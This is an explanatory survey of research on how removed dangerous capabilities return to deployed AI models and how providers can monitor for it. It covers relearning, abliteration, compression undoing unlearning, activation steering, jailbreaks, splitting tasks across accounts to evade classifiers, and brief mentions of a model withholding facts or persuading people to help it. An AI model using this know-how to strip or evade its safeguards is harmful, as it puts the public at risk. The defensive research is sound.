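# Monitoring deployed AI models for the return of dangerous capabilities

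## What it means for a dangerous capability to return

Companies that build large AI models test them before release for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could materially help someone cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. When a company finds such a capability, it tries to remove it or keep people from using it through safeguards, which are measures inside the model or around it. Reacquisition is the return of a dangerous capability, or of access to it, after a safeguard took it away. Monitoring for reacquisition means checking for this as long as people use the model.

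A test before release cannot rule out dangerous capabilities for good, because it covers one version of a model at one time. After release, customers retrain the model, connect it to new tools and look for ways around its restrictions. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a 2025 essay by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, adds theft to these risks. Testing before release does little to protect against a thief who takes the model itself instead of using the company's product.

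### Weights, training and release

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large web of simple computing units connected to each other. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. The finished model's knowledge and abilities are stored in these weights. Nobody writes them in by hand, so a developer can't remove knowledge of virology, for example, by deleting a line of code.

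The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes two main stages of training. Pre-training runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and gives the model its broad knowledge. Post-training then refines the model, largely through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data, such as a collection of medical scans. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which very few organisations can afford. Fine-tuning can cost a tiny fraction of that, so a great many people can afford to change an existing model.

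Whether users can alter a model's weights depends on how the developer releases it. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users reach it over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. In between, some providers of hosted models sell a fine-tuning service, where the customer supplies the data and the provider does the training, so the customer alters the weights without holding them. A developer can't take back published weights. Bengio and colleagues note that sites such as Hugging Face, where developers post models for download, can delete a file, which deters casual users, but anyone who has saved a copy keeps it.

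### How developers hold a capability back

The most basic approach is to keep the model from learning the capability by filtering hazardous text out of its training data, using lists of forbidden terms or software that recognises dangerous material. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, rank filtering among the most durable defences for models that anyone can download, since a later user cannot reactivate what the model never learned. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that most leading developers do some basic filtering, and that in one model with 6.9 billion weights, filtering resisted hostile fine-tuning ten times better than the best safeguards that developers add after training. But filtering also makes models less useful. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the example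 of research on pathogens, which helps a model assist with vaccines but could also help someone modify a dangerous microbe.

Unlearning comes later. It is training meant to remove particular knowledge or skills from a finished model, and the word "meant" carries some weight. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term for a strict standard. Let D be the training data, F the exact part of it that the model should forget, and R everything else. Training involves chance, so the comparison is between probability distributions over models. Unlearning is exact if the altered model, Θ′, has the same distribution as a model Θ_R that the developer trains from scratch on R alone. It is approximate if the gap between the two distributions, on some stated measure, stays within a tolerance τ:

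Dist( L(Θ′), L(Θ_R) ) ≤ τ

Work on dangerous capabilities rarely aims at exact unlearning, and often could not, because nobody can list all the documents in F, the data to be forgotten. Whether "forget bomb-making" covers only step-by-step instructions or also the chemistry behind them is a policy choice. On WMDP, a common test in this area, unlearning counts as successful when a model's accuracy falls on hazardous questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. Yoon and colleagues classify that as suppressing a capability, which is a weaker result than removing what the model learned from the training data. Rewording a question, asking it in another language or compressing the weights to save memory has brought back supposedly forgotten material. Even exact unlearning would not guarantee that the dangerous skill was gone, because the altered model would match one that had never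 seen F, and such a model might still work out the skill from R, the rest of the training data.

Refusal training changes a model's behaviour without removing the skill. Developers show the model examples of harmful requests that it should decline, or reward it for answers that human raters prefer. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that current methods do not alter the underlying capabilities. People in the field call a model without this training "helpful-only". METR gives the example of a helpful-only image generator, which would produce photorealistic pictures of any scene a user described.

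Finally, a provider can block the capability without changing the weights. A classifier is a smaller model that labels requests, answers or internal activity as harmful or harmless, so that the provider can stop an answer before it reaches the user. Account rules restrict who may use what, through identity checks, tiers of access and bans. Both safeguards require control of the computers on which the model runs, so *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) rules them out for open-weight models. A developer can still publish a classifier alongside the weights, which Tse and colleagues think has some value against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, but anyone running the model can switch it off.

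### What can come back

Data filtering and unlearning both target knowledge or skill, and either fails when the knowledge returns. Someone can put it back into the weights by fine-tuning, which is called relearning when it restores what filtering or unlearning had removed. Someone can also supply the missing material while the model runs, in the prompt or through a search tool, without changing the weights. Tse and colleagues point out that filtering offers no protection in that case, because the model can read and apply a procedure it cannot recall. A monitor who tests the model only without the added material or search tool will find nothing, because the model itself has not changed.

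Refusal training changes a model's willingness to use dangerous knowledge but leaves the knowledge in place, so undoing the training only requires changing the model's behaviour. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects experiments in which researchers did this by training models on a handful of harmful examples, in one case for under $200 of computing, and in another on a closed model through its own fine-tuning service. Abliteration edits the weights directly so that the model stops refusing. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around refusal training, and its effect lasts for the length of a conversation. A developer who tests only the refusing model therefore measures the safeguard and the capability together, and will not know how much capability remains once the refusals are removed.

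A user can regain access to a dangerous capability even if the model hasn't changed. For example, a banned customer can open a new account. The Frontier Model Forum also describes users who break a harmful task into innocent-looking steps, or spread it over several accounts, so that no classifier processes the whole task. Trusted access, which limits sensitive capabilities to users whose identity and purpose the provider has checked, creates another opening because an attacker may get in through one of those users. These routes get around classifiers and account rules. Someone who steals the weights avoids all of those safeguards at once and can also fine-tune away the model's refusals. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025.

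Lastly, the capability can turn up in a different model, where the original's safeguards don't apply, even if they work perfectly. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another to give it similar abilities, and Bengio and colleagues cite cases where about 1,000 examples from a leading model were enough to fine-tune a highly capable one. With open weights, the capability usually turns up in a derivative model, made by changing the original's weights. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to those of a model's developer, and their main concern is how these groups interact. A professional team can strip the safeguards from a model and post the result for ordinary users to download. The difficulty of removing a safeguard is therefore a poor guide to how many people will end up with a model that lacks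 it.

Other developers may also reach the same ability on their own. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a lag of several months. A provider that restricts a capability on its own service can therefore probably keep it out of reach for only a limited time. This is not reacquisition in the strict sense, since nobody has restored anything.

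These distinctions matter to anyone designing a monitor because each kind of return is detected differently. Testers can find restored knowledge with a test of skill and lost refusals by sending harmful requests. A returning user will show up only in account records, if at all. Finding a copy requires examining other people's models.

### From erased facts to continual testing

An early proposal to watch for relearning came from work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how an AI developer might write one. The simplest type of argument it describes is inability, meaning that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. This argument requires the system to stay incapable even as it learns, or as people modify it, during the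 period of use. The paper therefore proposes that auditors keep investigating after a system is approved and revoke the approval if the evidence changes.

An appendix to the paper turns this into a procedure for erased facts. The developer first filters out the facts that a dangerous plan would need, or makes the model unlearn them. It then keeps fine-tuning the model on related questions and answers to see whether the model relearns the erased facts. If it does, the developer resets the system's memory or erases the facts again. Fine-tuning is a stronger test than questioning, because a model that withholds a fact may keep doing so until some training brings it out. The proposal is a sketch of a few paragraphs with no experiment behind it, and it doesn't explain how to distinguish a fact the model had all along from one the test has just taught it.

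Clymer and colleagues rated the strongest safety argument the method could support as weak to moderate, because many harmful strategies need no particular facts. For instance, a system might persuade people to help it, and erasing the skills behind persuasion could damage its general reasoning. They were more optimistic about how the method would hold up as models improve, because some plans need specific facts however able the planner is. An attack on a server may be impossible without some knowledge of its operating system.

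*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a dangerous capability is more than a collection of dangerous facts. The paper describes knowledge as typically localised in a specific fact or pattern, while a capability arises when many pieces of knowledge interact, often across fields, and is spread through the model's weights. A model may therefore be able to assemble a capability from harmless parts even after a developer has erased every hazardous item on its list. For example, it might rebuild a security exploit from basic programming concepts or recover a chemical synthesis from the ordinary chemistry that remains. The paper adds that common unlearning methods tend to mask a capability more than eliminate it, and that testers usually measure the result straight away, which gives little insight into how the model behaves over a long period.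 It therefore calls for continuous monitoring of the effects of unlearning.

This argument is about how capabilities are built, and Barez and colleagues do not measure how often models rebuild one. The results on data filtering count against a strong version of it. If harmless knowledge were always enough to rebuild a capability, filtering out harmful data would achieve nothing, but it clearly has some effect in a model with 6.9 billion weights. That model is small, however, and one that reasons better presumably needs to be given fewer of the facts. The argument probably applies most to capabilities that depend mainly on general skill, such as hacking, and least to those that require an obscure recipe. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), the field cannot yet show for any deployed model that unlearning has removed the knowledge and not just concealed it.

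American policy on monitoring began with the question of whether to restrict open-weight models. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, it recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor these models and to act as they improved.

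### The monitoring cycle

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, defines monitoring as any type of measurement once a system is in at least partial working operation. For reacquisition, measurement is part of a loop in which somebody observes the model or its users, compares the observation with a baseline, decides whether the difference matters, responds, and starts again. The baseline is a record from a time when the developer judged the model acceptable, such as its scores on tests of dangerous skills or the share of harmful requests it refused. Participants in NIST's workshops also wanted "deviation thresholds", which set how far a measurement can depart from the baseline before it triggers a review or a correction. They also asked who can act on a finding, which depends heavily on who holds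 the model's weights.

| Step | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | The provider can see requests, answers, accounts and fine-tuning data, and can test each version it serves. | Download sites see what people upload. Companies that run the model see their own users. Researchers can test public derivatives. Nobody sees private use. |
| Compare | The provider holds the original model and its test results. | Anyone can test the original weights, but the developer's own results help only if it publishes them. |
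| Decide | The provider, ideally against thresholds it fixed in advance. | Each download site or company decides for its own service. The developer decides only about its next release. |
| Respond | The provider can block an answer, close an account, withdraw a fine-tuned version or repair the model for everyone. | A site can delete a file and a company can change its own service. Nobody can recall the copies. |

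The provider's column lists what a provider can do, but a provider may lack the staff, money or inclination to do it. Rao and colleagues list cost, a shortage of qualified people and a lack of reliable reference data to check results against among the barriers to monitoring. Open-weight models pose a more basic difficulty. Tse and colleagues suggest using indirect signals, such as abuse on comparable hosted models, which may hint at how people are using downloaded ones, but they concede that these signals still leave a gap in monitoring.

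Open-weight models also need a different baseline. Tse and colleagues argue that before release, while the developer can still hold the model back, it should assess the most that a well-resourced group could extract from the weights by fine-tuning. Later observers can then compare derivatives against that estimate. If a derivative scores above it, someone has got more out of the weights than the developer did, and the developer underestimated the risk when it decided to release them, whereas a lower score shows a risk the developer had already accepted.

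## How removed capabilities come back

How closely to watch a model depends on how easily a removed capability returns. Researchers test this by trying to restore hazardous knowledge that a model has lost, then comparing its scores before and after on a test such as WMDP. Each WMDP question has four possible answers, so random guessing scores about 25%. Researchers usually measure the effort needed to restore the knowledge in tokens, which are the words and word fragments a model reads, or in training steps. In each step, the model processes a small batch of text and the training algorithm adjusts the weights once.

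### Relearning on related text

Training a model on the hazardous text itself for long enough will restore the knowledge, however the developer removed it. Much milder text often works too. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested this on a model with 7 billion weights that had unlearned the WMDP material. They picked 15 questions, found public articles on the same subjects and had another model write paragraphs of general background, making sure the text answered none of the test questions directly. An AI judge then scored answers to 70 questions, asked without the multiple-choice options. The original model averaged 5.92. Three unlearning methods cut that to between 1 and 1.67, and fine-tuning on the harmless background raised it to between 5.08 and 5.2.

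Hu and colleagues trained a model on the Harry Potter novels, made it unlearn them, and then fine-tuned it on excerpts that left out every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger". The model began to produce the name again. The excerpts could not have supplied it, so some record of it must have survived in the weights. The researchers suggest that forgotten facts stay correlated with related ones, so training on some of them restores the rest. Recovery was harder when the model had undergone more unlearning.

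This kind of fine-tuning makes small changes to many weights that together reverse the effect of unlearning. On a hosted model the provider can inspect the customer's training data, but the data may look harmless, and screening it by topic may not help much. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compared two kinds of harmless text on a benchmark about fictional writers. Text that shared only its sentence structure with the forgotten material restored more of it than text on the same topic did. In one comparison, text on the same topic restored nothing after many training steps, while a few steps on sentences with a similar structure brought the forgotten words back. The effect may be weaker for virology, which is very different from short questions about fictional people. But a provider that searches training data only for dangerous subjects has no good reason to trust a clean result, and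 would do better to test the fine-tuned model.

### Training on unrelated text

Fine-tuning can restore a removed capability even when the data isn't close to the hazardous subject. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. Their model scored 64.4% on the biology part of WMDP, and 29.9% after RMU, an unlearning method that trains a model to scramble its internal activity when a hazardous subject comes up. They then fine-tuned it on ten samples of the material it was supposed to keep, which by design excluded the hazardous knowledge. The score rose to 61.6%, and the model lost less than two points on a test of general knowledge. Ten harmless samples cannot teach a model the answers to hundreds of questions about dangerous biology, so RMU must have left much of that knowledge in the model.

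The material to be kept included general biology, so it was arguably not wholly unrelated. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) removed this ambiguity by using small image classifiers, where they knew exactly which pictures the model had to forget. Working with small models also let them train a second one from scratch without those pictures, which is the strict standard for unlearning. When the forgotten pictures were unusual airplanes, both the unlearned model and the retrained one classified about half of them correctly, since a model can recognise many airplanes from having seen others. The researchers then trained both models further on the retained pictures alone. The unlearned model's accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100%, while the retrained model's stayed at 50%. This difference can only be a leftover of the original training. It did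 not appear when the forgotten pictures were typical ones, which a model can classify without having seen them.

Marosi and Antal (*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, 2026) found that a removed skill can also come back during training that doesn't reward it. They trained language models on records of chess games and scored how well the models got a king out of check, on a scale from 0 to 1. They made some models unlearn this skill, then resumed ordinary training but gave no credit for correct replies to check. Within 12 training steps, these models' scores had returned to between 0.81 and 0.91. The scores of models that had never been trained on replies to check changed by less than 0.03.

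A user can undo unlearning by accident. For example, a company that fine-tunes an unlearned model on its customer-service records might restore hazardous knowledge and never find out. A monitor would find nothing suspicious in the training data, and the company's account would look normal. Only testing the fine-tuned model for the removed knowledge would reveal the change.

### Why unlearning often hides knowledge

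Łucki and colleagues also recovered knowledge without any further training. As a model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called activations. This list represents a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where certain directions correspond to features of the text or of the model's behaviour. Łucki and colleagues found directions that unlearning had introduced and cancelled them while the model ran. They also searched for text that would disrupt the unlearning when placed before a question, and deleted small groups of weights that seemed responsible for the unlearning. For comparison, they applied the same methods to a model trained to refuse questions on the same subjects. The table gives accuracy on the biology questions, where the original model scored 64.4%.

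| Attempt at recovery | RMU unlearning | NPO unlearning | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning on ten harmless samples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Cancelling directions in the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Adding an optimised string to the prompt | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Deleting up to 2.4% of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |

Deleting weights cannot add knowledge to a model, so the gains in the bottom row are especially hard to explain if unlearning had erased anything. NPO, a general-purpose unlearning method, held up better than RMU, but neither was clearly more robust than refusal training, which is not expected to remove knowledge.

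Testing a model only through prompts gives a lower bound on what it can do, and in experiments by Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) that bound was far too low. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, they applied eight unlearning methods to a model that had scored 70% on the biology questions, which lowered its score to between 24% and 32%. They then compared five prompt attacks with six that tamper with the model's weights or activations. The best prompt attack on each unlearned model reached only 27% to 39%. The best tampering attack reached 57% to 71% for seven of the eight methods, and fine-tuning could undo leading methods within 16 steps. For the eighth method, TAR, the best tampering attack reached only 36%, but TAR had damaged the model so badly that it struggled to write fluent text.

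Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for why the changes reverse so quickly. A model's activations vary mostly along a few main directions, which many kinds of text share. Common unlearning methods push mainly along these directions, and later training pushes them back. In a simplified mathematical model, the share of the change that relearning reverses along direction k is

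R_k ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ_k² T)

where σ_k² is how much the activations vary along that direction, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. Where σ_k² is large, R_k approaches 1 after a few steps. Where it is small, the same training hardly reverses anything. Measurements on a model with 8 billion weights fit this picture, with recovery along the main directions often above 90%.

Their test also distinguishes knowledge that survived unlearning from knowledge that was newly taught, which the proposal by Clymer and colleagues does not do. Xiao and colleagues split the hazardous material into two parts that share as little information as possible. The model unlearns both parts, relearns one, and then answers questions on the other. The original model scored 57.6% on computer security. RMU lowered the score to 28.7%, and relearning raised it to 54.6%. With a combination of newer techniques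 that pushes along the minor directions, relearning raised the score only from 25.9% to 31.6%. Unlearning can be less fragile than it was with the early methods, but these figures cover one kind of attack, and a method designed around one attack may fail against another.

A low test score does not show whether unlearning removed a capability or only suppressed it. Ataee and Triantafillou (*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, 2026) measured how much 12 unlearning methods changed the sensitivity of a model's weights to hazardous text. In one model, RMU changed this sensitivity by about 7%, while three other methods changed it by less than 0.1%. They caution that even a large change does not prove that the capability was removed.

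Developers may be able to predict how well unlearning will last without attacking every version of a model. Siddiqui and colleagues found that models resisted relearning better when unlearning had moved their weights further from the original values. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, found that which weights had moved mattered more. Their score is higher when the changes fall on weights that matter more for the forgotten material than for other material. Across 30 unlearned models, the score's correlation with later recovery was −0.78, compared with −0.36 for distance alone. Computing the score requires the weights from before and after unlearning, so outsiders usually can't do it. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues also say that the argument behind the score is weaker when the attacker has some of the forgotten data.

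### Compression

People usually compress a model by quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a small number of values. *QUAIL* (2026) explains how rounding can undo unlearning. If the weights lie between w_min and w_max, and the compressed model stores each in N bits, the spacing between neighbouring values is

Δ = (w_max − w_min) / 2^N

Suppose unlearning changes a weight from w to w′. If the change is much smaller than the step width Δ, both values will usually round to the same number, so the compressed model will have the same weight it would have had without unlearning. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) gives typical figures for a model with 8 billion weights: unlearning changes each weight by about 0.000001, while the steps in a common 4-bit format are about 0.00084 wide. If the weights are spread evenly within the steps, only about one in 840 will round differently because of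 unlearning.

In that paper's experiments, compression brought back some knowledge after every standard unlearning method tested, but test scores rose by only 0.06 to 0.07. The paper proposes concentrating the change in the few weights that hold the knowledge, so that each one moves far enough to survive rounding. *KUDA* (2026) reports another unlearning method whose effect on hazardous knowledge survived both 8-bit and 4-bit compression. Vulnerability to compression therefore depends on the unlearning method, and developers can check for it before release.

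When compressing a model restores a removed capability, a monitor has very little to notice. Compression involves no training data or suspicious request, and the person doing it may only want the model to fit on a laptop. A hosted provider can cause the same problem by testing the full model and then serving a compressed one to save money. The visible sign is the file format, so the sensible precaution is to test the model in every format people will run.

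### Abliteration

Abliteration is based on a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's activations. Łucki and colleagues adapted this finding for their own experiments. Comparing the model's average activations on requests it refuses with those on requests it answers gives an estimate of the direction. Abliteration then changes the weights so that the layers can no longer produce activity along it. The model still represents the subject of a harmful request, but it no longer produces the signal that would have led it to refuse.

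Abliteration does not rely on fine-tuning, so defences against fine-tuning do not stop it. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that abliteration and another training-free attack succeeded in 16% to 97% of cases against models whose safeguards alone had kept the rate below 10%.

Newer models are somewhat more resistant to abliteration, but not consistently. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared five pairs of older and newer open-weight models. After the standard kind of abliteration, the newer model refused more often than the older one in four pairs, by between 4.7 and 36.9 percentage points, but only two of those increases were statistically clear. With a different technique, the refusal rate was 34.4 points higher in the newer Qwen model than in the older one, but 26 points lower in the newer Gemma model. Developers can't assume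 that a new model will resist abliteration because its predecessor did.

The clearest sign of abliteration is a sharp fall in refusals while scores on knowledge tests stay about the same. Anyone who has the original weights can also compare them with the altered model's. There may be subtler signs too. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) tested models from two families on decision tasks that the original versions never refused. After abliteration, models from both families were more optimistic, gave longer justifications and used fewer words of uncertainty. Expressed confidence rose in one family and fell in the other. These side effects might help a monitor recognise an altered model from its answers alone, but the monitor would need a separate profile for each original model, and two families are little evidence for a general test.

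### What data filtering withstands

The strongest evidence that removal can last comes from models that never learned the material. For *Deep Ignorance* (2026), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They used a list of technical terms to flag documents that might contain hazardous biology. The stricter filter removed all of these, about 8% of the main training set. The milder one used a classifier to review some of the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

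They then fine-tuned the models on scientific papers about the filtered subjects for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted relearning throughout, whereas earlier safeguards had rarely lasted more than a few dozen steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not raise their scores on hazardous biology either. Fine-tuning on the same text quickly weakened circuit breaking, a safeguard added after training that disrupts a model's activations when a hazardous subject is detected. Filtering thus seems to prevent the accidental return of capabilities that makes unlearning so hard to rely on.

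Marosi and Antal provide a cleaner comparison, because their chess models differed only in how they had come to lack the skill. To reach the same level, models that had never had it needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens as models that had learned and then lost it. Actively suppressing a capability during the original training may make it even harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of a training set and also repeatedly pushed the model away from medical knowledge as it learned everything else. At 1 billion weights, an attacker needed over 20 times as many tokens to make this model match an unfiltered one as to do the same with a model trained with filtering alone.

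Other results make the 10,000 steps less impressive. When Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, varied how aggressively they trained, one of O'Brien's filtered models passed 60% on the biology questions after a small fraction of those steps. The unfiltered version had reached only about 50%, so the training apparently did more than restore what filtering had removed, but the result still shows that a count of steps means little unless the attacker has tried more than one way of training. Marosi and Antal add that 300 million tokens is only 0.055% of the models' original training data.

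Filtering training data can also remove less of a capability than one might expect. In another experiment, Marosi and Antal trained chess models only on games in which no check ever occurred. When shown a check for the first time, these models ranked the human player's move first among the legal replies in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models with full training. They had not fully learned which moves were legal, but they had learned much of the judgement needed to choose between them. This gives some support to Barez and colleagues' argument that a model can assemble a capability from harmless parts.

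### Supplying the missing knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues also measured how well filtered models use knowledge supplied in the prompt. The models did well on 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers when the relevant abstract came with the question. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, because it interferes with the model's use of the text as well as its recall. But none of the defences they tried stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

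A hint in the prompt is sometimes enough to bring back a removed capability. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers made three models unlearn 20 well-known computer science algorithms and then asked the models to work them out again. Without hints, the three models recovered 11 of the 20 between them. With detailed hints, versions of one small model solved a particular problem 37.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% for the original model given the same hints. A prompt can therefore do more than restore the capability that the developer removed.

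When a model regains a removed capability through search, the only traces are the prompts, search queries and retrieved documents. A hosted provider can examine these if it keeps them. Testers can also estimate the risk in advance by giving the model the search tools its users will have.

### Recovery cost as a measure

Asking whether a capability is gone for good has an unhelpful answer, because enough training will teach it to almost any model. The useful question is what it would cost to bring back. Marosi and Antal express the cost as a ratio:

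recovery cost = tokens needed to regain the skill ÷ tokens a new model of the same size needs to learn it

A result near 1 means the attacker gains almost nothing by starting from the protected model, while a result near 0 means the model needed little further training to regain the capability. In one test, researchers removed 97% of the documents about the programming language Rust from the training data of a model with 7 billion weights. The filtered model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, against 76% for an unfiltered one. Closing half of that gap took 2.1% of the tokens the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy from scratch.

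Two models can both fail a yes-or-no test of dangerous knowledge even when one is only a few training steps from passing it. Marosi and Antal took pairs of models that had all scored close to the minimum on a missing skill and tried to predict which would regain it with less training. Predictions based on the test scores were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Predictions based on how far each model's general training had advanced were right 85% of the time.

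The ratio leaves out some of an attacker's costs. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one full fine-tuning run like those O'Brien and colleagues used would cost about $50 in computing if the attacker already had suitable data. Data may be the larger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP data sets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and think good fine-tuning data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars, hundreds of times the price of the computing. Truly dangerous data might be even harder to collect, since WMDP is a fairly harmless stand-in for it.

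This obstacle disappears where the data is public. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models, of the kind biologists use to predict the effects of mutations, on data with all viral proteins removed. Restoring the lost performance on viruses cost less than $80 even for the largest model, which had 3 billion weights, because the missing sequences are in open databases. The repair also made the models slightly worse on other proteins, which is a possible but faint trace of it. The researchers tested how well the models predicted properties of viral proteins, and they do not claim to know how much that ability would help someone cause harm.

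It is unclear how the effort needed to recover a capability changes as models grow. For the protein models, recovery took steeply more computing as size increased, and a steeply larger share of the original training tokens. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that this share fell with size in language models of up to 1.8 billion weights. The training needed to undo unlearning fell even faster, and in the largest of those models, reversing RMU took one-thirteenth as many tokens as reversing the most precise form of filtering. Marosi and Antal found that recovery became easier as a given model trained for longer on other things. All of these experiments used models far smaller than today's leading ones, so an estimate from a small model is a poor substitute for testing the large one.

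Some developers try to raise the cost directly by making a model hard to train. Rosati and colleagues analyse this with a standard result from optimisation theory, in which the number of training steps grows in proportion to

(L × d)² / ε²

Here d is the distance between the current weights and weights that have the capability, L describes how sharply the error curves as the weights change, and ε is how precise the result must be. In fine-tuning, d is usually small because the model already has most of what it needs, so a defender has to raise L. Rosati and colleagues built a method that does this without changing the model's answers, and ordinary fine-tuning then failed. They also proved that an attacker who understands the defence can restore fast training by enlarging the model, and that the resources this takes rise only in proportion to the model's size. The proof covers a broad class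 of such methods, though they may still prevent accidents and stop unskilled attackers.

### How often and how closely to monitor

A provider can decide when to test based on how much training it takes to restore a capability. If ten harmless samples are enough, any customer's fine-tuning job might restore it, and the provider has to test every fine-tuned version before anyone uses it. If recovery takes hundreds of millions of tokens on a specialised subject, the provider can concentrate on the few large jobs that could achieve it and check the others more lightly. In both cases, a change to the model, including compression or a new search tool, is a better trigger for testing than a fixed schedule, because a capability can return in minutes and then go unnoticed until the next scheduled test.

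The gap that Che and colleagues found between prompting and tampering determines how closely to test a model. Questions alone may be enough for a routine check on a hosted model whose weights nobody has changed. When a developer wants to rely on unlearning, or when customers can fine-tune the model, the test should include a short relearning run, with separate questions held back for scoring. Testers should record how much training it took to reach a worrying score. A fall in that amount from one version to the next is an early warning, because it can happen while the ordinary test score is still no better than guessing.

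For an open-weight model, most of this work has to happen before release. If unlearning is the only safeguard against a capability, the developer should assume that the capability will be available soon after the weights are, and decide on that basis whether to publish them. Filtering justifies more confidence, but its protection can weaken later even if the original weights stay the same. For instance, someone might publish a well-prepared data set that removes the attacker's largest expense. The developer therefore needs to update its estimate of recovery cost when data, computing prices or training methods change, even if no altered copy has appeared.

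## Testing a model again after release

A provider can check a hosted model for the return of a dangerous capability by repeating the tests it ran before release. However, a score can rise by chance when the model has not changed, or stay the same while the capability becomes much easier to restore.

### The testing procedure

The tester starts by recording baseline scores for the version that the provider has approved. These should cover general knowledge as well as dangerous skills and refusals. The record should also list the test conditions, such as the model's instructions, tools, compression format and number of attempts per question. Otherwise nobody can tell later whether a higher score came from a change in the model or from more favorable conditions.

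For the same reason, the provider should keep a working copy of the baseline version. Testers keep finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities, a process called elicitation. If a new technique raises a score from 26% to 36%, testers can try it on the baseline version to see whether the model itself has changed. Because elicitation keeps improving, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do.

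The next step is to choose which events or dates will trigger a new test. The main triggers are changes such as a weight update, a new tool or a customer's fine-tuning job. Tests on fixed dates are a backup for changes that nobody reported to the testing team.

Testers then have to try about as hard as a real attacker would to bring out the model's dangerous capabilities. The EU's code of practice for advanced AI models calls for this effort to match the abilities of likely misusers, according to *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of companies' testing practices by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. Examples include giving the model more computing time, better tools and some fine-tuning.

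Finally, the tester compares the scores with the baseline, and the provider decides what to do. The provider should settle beforehand what action each result will lead to, because a team that has already announced an update will be tempted to explain away a bad score. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "alert thresholds", which are meant to give warning if a model might reach a dangerous level before its next full assessment. Acting on a bad score is easiest before an update goes live, when the provider can hold the update back.

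### Fine-tuning a copy

The stronger test is a short relearning run on a copy of the model. The tester pauses training at set points to score the copy, then repeats the run on the baseline version to see which reaches a worrying score sooner.

Suppose the baseline needs 2,000 training steps to go from 25% to 35%, while the new version needs 200. Both score 25% before the extra training, so an ordinary test would show no difference, even though an attacker would need only a tenth as much training with the new version.

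The comparison is fair only if both versions get the same data, settings and scoring. The tester should also try more than one way of training and repeat each run, because the order of the training text affects the result.

This test costs more than asking the model a set of questions, so providers might save it for weight updates and occasional scheduled checks. It also leaves the tester with a copy of the model that may have the dangerous capability, which the provider has to delete or guard at least as carefully as the original weights.

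### How many questions a test needs

The size of a test depends on the smallest change the provider wants to catch and on the errors it will accept. Suppose the provider wants to detect a rise from 25%, the score from guessing on four-option questions, to 35%. It accepts a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning that the test wrongly flags 1% of models that are still guessing. It also wants 90% power, meaning that the test catches 90% of models that have reached 35%. A standard approximation gives the number of questions, n:

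n = [ (z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

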